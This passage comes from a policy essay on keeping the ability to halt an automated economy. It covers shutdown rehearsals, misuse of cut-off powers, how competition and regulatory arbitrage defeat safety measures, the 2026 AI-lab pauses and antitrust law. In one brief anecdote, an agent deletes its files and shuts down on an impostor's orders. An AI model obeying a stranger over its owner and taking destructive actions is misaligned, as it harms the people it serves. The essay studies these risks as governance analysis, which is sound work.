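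A town could rehearse by running on its own wells for a day each year. The rehearsal would show whether the pumps started, whether hospitals had enough water, how many people still knew how to run the system and whether the town's dependence was growing. Critch and Russell want institutions to keep assessing whether humanity can still shut the algorithmic economy down, and a rehearsal would test this more directly than a report by the companies involved.

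A rehearsal could damage equipment or interrupt treatment, so a town might test one district at a time. But separate tests can hide a shared weakness. If each district borrows water from its neighbours during its own test, every test succeeds, even though the town would run out of water if all the districts stopped at once.

### Mistakes and abuse

A body that could cut off computing or electricity might use that authority wrongly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department replaced it with another order that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Courts may therefore give limited protection against a mistaken stop, and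 the economic damage can outlast the stop.

Governments can also use a cut-off against opponents. In February 2022 Canada invoked emergency powers during protests by truck drivers and their supporters, and banks froze some protesters' accounts without a court order. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that invoking those powers was unreasonable. If people bought food and earned their living through AI agents, losing access to those agents could be worse than losing a bank account.

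An impostor might also give the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. A national system for cutting off computing would be an even more valuable target. Requiring two separate bodies to confirm each order would make the system harder to misuse, but it would also delay a justified stop.

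Perez proposes that each emergency order name the activity to stop, give reasons, set the conditions for restarting and expire after a short time unless officials show that it is still necessary. The companies affected could ask for a prompt review. These limits suit a sudden danger, but companies in a slow-growing web could wait for the order to expire and resume with the same machines.

In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. It set no return date, and in November 2020 it allowed only aircraft with specified repairs to fly again. A similar order could keep a web's supplies cut off until the companies showed that the town's wells would stay above a safe level.

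An order without an end date gives officials more power over businesses that may have broken no law. It also requires them to know what would make a restart safe. Aviation engineers could describe the repairs that the 737 MAX needed, and a town can measure the water in its wells. Nobody has worked out an equivalent test for a whole automated economy.

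## Whether these measures survive competition

A country that cuts off a web's supplies gives up the business the web would have brought, and each of the other measures also takes someone's time or money. Competition can then defeat a measure if firms that comply lose customers to firms that do not, if trade moves to channels the measure does not reach, or if other countries loosen their rules to attract the business, as in version 1c of Critch's story.

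### How much trade a measure has to cover

The earlier model of closing firms can also illustrate measures that only make trade less profitable. The numbers are again invented. Suppose a measure cuts returns by a share d on the transactions it covers, and it covers a share k of the web's transactions. The reinvestment ratio becomes:

R(1 − dk)

If a web grows by 20 per cent a round (R = 1.2), a measure that cuts returns by a fifth (d = 0.2) lowers the ratio to 0.96 when it covers all transactions, and the web shrinks. When the measure covers only half of them, the ratio is 1.08 and the web still grows by 8 per cent a round. Growth stops only when the measure covers about 83 per cent of transactions.

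To stop a web of transactions from growing, a measure must cover a share of them equal to (1 − 1/R)/d, where R is the web's growth ratio per round without the measure and d is the fraction by which the measure cuts returns. In the faster web, which grows by 20 per cent a round, a measure that halved returns would need to cover a third of the transactions. In a slower web that grew by 5 per cent a round, the original measure, which cuts returns by a fifth, would need to cover 24 per cent. A measure that cut returns by a tenth could not stop the faster web from growing, because even full coverage would leave the ratio at 1.08.

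### Careful firms shrink and careless ones grow

Coverage can also fall even if no firm stops complying. Suppose firms with 90 per cent of the web's business comply in all their dealings, and the rest ignore the measure. The compliant firms shrink by 4 per cent a round while the others grow by 20 per cent. The web as a whole shrinks by 1.6 per cent in the first round and keeps shrinking through the third, so the measure at first appears to be a success. But the web starts growing again in the fourth round, and after ten rounds the firms that ignore the measure have slightly more than half of the business.

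If a measure covered 90 per cent of every firm's own trade, no firm would outgrow the others by avoiding it. A charge on something all firms have to buy comes closer to such even coverage than a pledge that only careful firms sign.

AI developers have found such a pledge hard to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. With that condition, the promise applies only when pausing would do the company fairly little competitive harm.

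In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Perez, it called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development deliberately, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The signatories work under that pressure, so their description is good evidence that it exists, though they also had a reason to blame it for their employers' decisions.

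### The pauses of 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him the same day.

Eight days later, an OpenAI model connected to the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training after 11 days, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow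 comparable standards.

The same day, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken several voluntary steps. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

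Companies can slow down without their rivals, at least briefly. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he had earlier written that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. These cases suggest that a company can wait for about as long as its lead lasts. A company with no lead would have much less room to slow down.

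The delay is also small compared with the company's current pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would bring almost 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace.

It is harder to tell what the pauses cost the companies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue barely grew between the end of September and the end of November. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and an 11-day break in training could hardly explain two months of flat sales.

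Meanwhile, companies kept releasing products; the restraint was mostly in training, which customers do not see. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposal, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

A rival has little reason to match a pause it cannot verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It still thinks the schedule changed, because Anthropic also reported a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would be legally risky. Outside evaluators were supposed to make such claims easier to check, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving them the full access an employee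 has, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei now says voluntary measures are not enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, his reason is that a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. He wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps develop its successors, and to let regulators block dangerous training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his first essay.

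The AI industry is a fairly easy test for voluntary restraint. It has a handful of leading companies, their heads know one another, and many of their employees want to slow down. A production web could have thousands of companies, with few employees to object.

### When trade moves somewhere else

In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek measured how much lending shifted to banks that a rule didn't cover. British regulators had required particular banks to fund more of their lending with their own capital, and those banks responded by lending less. British branches of foreign banks, which were subject to their home countries' requirements, lent more and replaced about a third of the reduction, so most of the rule's effect survived.

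A Swedish tax did much worse. In 1986 Sweden doubled its tax on share trading, so that buying a share and selling it again cost 2 per cent. Steven Umlauf, in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (1993), found that 60 per cent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

Britain has kept a similar tax, now 0.5 per cent, for decades. Both the lower rate and the design help. Sweden taxed trades through Swedish brokers, so an investor could avoid the tax by using a broker in London. Britain taxes the transfer of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives, and the buyer generally cannot register as the owner without paying. Investors can still avoid the tax with contracts that follow a share's price, but these do not make them owners of the share.

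A measure on automated companies would be harder to avoid if it applied to the ownership of land or buildings, which a local registry records. A measure on computing time would be easier to avoid because a company can buy computing time in another country, just as traders could use a foreign broker instead of a Swedish one.

In the coverage model, a firm leaves if moving costs it less than the measure does. To stop a web that grows by 20 per cent a round, a measure must cut returns by at least a sixth, so it will last only if moving would cost firms at least a sixth of their returns. Fewer firms would leave under a milder measure, but it could not stop the web.

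### Countries that compete for the business

Countries may cut corporate tax rates sharply to attract companies. According to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, the average corporate tax rate fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018. They estimate that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

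Small countries have the most to gain from loosening first. Suppose automated companies make profits of 1,000 in a large country and 10 in a small one, and both countries tax profits at 20 per cent. If the small country halves its rate and attracts 50 of the large country's profits, its revenue rises from 2 to 6. The large country's revenue falls from 200 to 190. It would collect only 100 if it halved its rate to win the business back, so it does better to accept the loss.

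With ordinary tax havens, the race can stop there. A production web is more dangerous because the business that escapes can reinvest and grow. If that business started at 50 and grew by 20 per cent a round, it would exceed the original 1,000 after 17 rounds. This assumes that the small country has enough land, materials and electricity, which many tax havens lack.

A company also needs more from a country than weak rules. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma, in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), found that banks moved money towards countries with lighter regulation, especially if those countries were developed and protected property and creditors well. Automated companies with expensive factories would probably also want reliable courts, so a country with no effective government may be a poor refuge. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes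 (RAAPs)* cites work showing that industries have sometimes raced towards higher or middling standards.

Amodei argues against a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore combines his proposed rules with tighter controls on chip exports, which would give American companies more time to be careful. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

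Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter rule, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. A ban in one country would not stop foreign competition, and a stricter rule gives developers more reason to move abroad.

### Making evasion cost more than compliance

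A country with many customers can make leaving expensive for companies. Suppose a steelmaker sells 30 per cent of its output in Europe, and a European rule would cut its total returns by 20 per cent. If breaking the rule means losing its European sales and it cannot replace them, complying is cheaper. If it can sell half of that steel elsewhere, breaking the rule costs only 15 per cent of its returns, so it will break the rule.

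The rule would have to apply to the whole corporate group. Otherwise the steelmaker could set up a compliant subsidiary for Europe and carry on as before elsewhere. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International divided its business among countries, and no regulator supervised all of it. After regulators closed it in 1991, the United States passed a law that generally requires foreign banks that want to open there to show that a home regulator supervises the whole group.

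Access to large markets also helped create the first international capital standards for banks. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common rules and indicated that they might apply them to foreign banks in their markets. Japan and the other leading financial countries then joined an agreement, which the Basel Committee of banking supervisors published in 1988. The committee has no legal power over any country. Its standards have lasted because banks want to do business in the countries that apply them, though governments still delay or weaken the standards. Britain and the European Union have postponed parts of the newest rules while waiting to see what the United States would do.

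Card networks can enforce rules without a treaty. Until 2015, the bank that issued an American card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so shops had little reason to buy terminals that read security chips. In October of that year, the networks shifted the loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop could not read it. Visa reported that by March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 87 per cent at shops that had adopted the technology. Fraudsters increasingly turned to online purchases, where the chip offered no protection.

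An agent marketplace could use the same method by making anyone who deals with an unidentified agent cover the losses if the deal is fraudulent. Sellers who now prefer not to check agents' identities would have a reason to do so. If most businesses refused unidentified agents, an agent without a credential would have few trading partners. But the lawful trades of a production web harm neither buyer nor seller, so shifting fraud losses would not discourage them. To restrain those trades, the credential would have to come with other duties, such as a limit on farmland purchases.

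The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Its members stopped importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from those countries, and later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose more export markets as more countries joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because of the trade restrictions and partly because a fund paid poorer countries' costs and chemical companies had developed substitutes.

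The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A border measure against a production web would face the same difficulty, because steel made entirely by unsupervised machines looks like any other steel. The European Union's carbon border charge offers one way around this. Importers of steel and some other goods must account for the emissions from making them, and if they lack verified figures, officials use default values. Importers could pay a default charge unless they had records of who approved the main transactions behind a product. Small foreign producers with poor records would often pay too much, and their governments might retaliate.

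All these methods work best while automated companies still need people as customers. If the steelmaker's European sales fell from 30 per cent to 10 per cent of its output, complying with a rule that costs 20 per cent would no longer be worthwhile. Once automated companies traded mostly with each other, they could ignore their former customers, so governments would have to apply pressure before then.

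### Customers who pay more for safer agents

Companies might choose safer agents without any threat if customers paid enough for them. But customers often cannot tell which agents are safe, and this can drive the safer ones out of the market. George Akerlof described this kind of adverse selection in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example.

Suppose a safe agent's services are worth 130 to a customer and cost 120 to provide, while an unsafe agent's are worth 100 and cost 90. If half the agents are safe and nobody can tell them apart, customers will pay at most the average value, 115. Safe agents lose money at that price and leave, after which customers will pay only 100. If customers trusted a certificate that cost 5, a safe agent could buy one, charge up to 130 and make a profit.

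This works because the customer gets the benefit of safety. If the benefit of 30 went to a town that kept its drinking water, the customer would pay only 100 with or without the certificate. Certificates are therefore more promising against fraud and unreliable agents than against the harm from a production web. Governments and other large buyers could insist on certified suppliers anyway, but they would have to pay higher prices.

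Employees can also reward careful companies. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Critics of this "Race to the Top" say candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and thezvi argues that a company that leads by example also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. This pressure also wouldn't work on fully automated companies, because they wouldn't need to recruit people.

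### Permission to slow down together

If each company is willing to slow down as long as the others do too, the simplest solution is an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why American competition law makes this risky. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like one.

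Felstead describes a dilemma in designing a pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that rivals will follow. A promise to stop, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. If each company instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still stop another's work.

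The companies might argue that the pause protected the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, saying that cheap work could be dangerous. The court held that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies' public support for Amodei's first essay was part of an illegal agreement. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but say that a joint slowdown would give paying customers less for their money.

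Officials have been sceptical about granting an antitrust exemption. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, says that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief invited companies to discuss specific concerns instead. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not cover agreements about output or release timing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

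They have reason to be suspicious. If fifty companies cut output by 10 per cent and prices rose by 15 per cent, their revenue would increase by 3.5 per cent while their costs fell. The companies would want that agreement even if it did nothing for safety. A government could remove the extra profit by setting the lower output cap itself and auctioning the right to produce under it.

A Dutch case shows what a competition authority might do with an agreement between companies that benefits outsiders. Supermarkets and poultry companies planned to sell only chicken from birds raised in better conditions. The authority objected in 2015 because it calculated that the improvements would cost €1.46 a kilogram, while shoppers valued them at 82 cents. By 2020 it found that the supermarkets had separately gone beyond the planned standard, after pressure from campaigners and shoppers. Similar pressure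 would be harder to put on an automated mine that sells only to other companies.

Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. A company that obeys such a law is plainly not conspiring with its rivals. The law would also work for a production web, since thousands of companies could hardly negotiate a slowdown themselves. The objection is that large companies may shape the law in their own favor. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, said of Amodei's plan that big laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but smaller developers could not. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection but leaves smaller companies uncovered.

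### Taxes that weaken the incentive

A tax on trades between agents could reduce the pressure to produce without requiring companies to agree on anything. If a web grows by 20 per cent a round and its resources change hands five times in each round, a tax of about 3.6 per cent on every sale would be enough to stop the growth. The revenue could go to people to partly make up for their lost wages.

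Companies could avoid most of this tax by merging. If five companies became one, four of the five sales would become internal transfers, and the web would again grow by nearly 16 per cent a round. The mergers would also hide those transfers from anyone monitoring sales. The tax would apply to useful trade too, so agents that saved households money on electricity would pay it along with those that supplied robot factories.

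Most countries already have a value added tax, but it would do little about a closed web that sold nothing to households. Businesses usually reclaim the tax on what they buy from one another, so the burden falls on sales to households, and such a web would pay almost none.

A tax on harm is better targeted. Suppose one steelmaker can produce a tonne for 100 but does harm of 15 to its neighbours, while another spends 105 and does harm of 2. Without a tax, the first steelmaker wins the order. If each pays a tax equal to its harm, their costs become 115 and 107, so competition favours the more careful company. Merging would not reduce this tax, because the combined company would still do the same harm.

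Companies could still move to countries that do not charge for the harm, but they may not if the charge is modest. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. But permits were fairly cheap in the period studied, and factories received many of them free, so the finding is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a charge large enough to stop a harmful automated process.

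Both taxes would raise prices, which would hurt poorer households most unless they received some of the revenue. A government could also come to depend on the revenue, and might then hesitate to shut down the companies that paid the taxes even when it had good reason to.

### Costs, evasion and coverage compared

The figures for supply cut-offs in this table assume a web that grows by 20 per cent a round.

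| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who gains by evading it | Coverage it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Companies whose deals have to wait, and whoever pays the reviewers | Companies that close deals while their rivals wait | Nearly all transfers of the protected resource, such as a district's farmland, but not the rest of the web's trade |
| Identification | Sellers who check credentials, and owners who lose some privacy | Agents without credentials, and the sellers who serve them | Very high, because a single unrecorded trade can hide a circuit |
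| Liability | Companies with assets, and their insurers | Companies with few assets, and owners who take the profits out early | Every company that could do the same harm, or those that cannot pay will take over the business |
| Automatic halts | Everyone who needs to trade during the halt | Marketplaces that stay open, and companies that trade there | A single exchange if all the trade goes through it, and otherwise every marketplace that could replace it |
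| Supply cut-offs | People who depend on the web, and suppliers that lose customers | Foreign suppliers, and companies with their own generators or chips | About 21 per cent of the web's trade if substitutes rescue a fifth of what the cut-off reaches, but even full coverage fails if they rescue nine-tenths |
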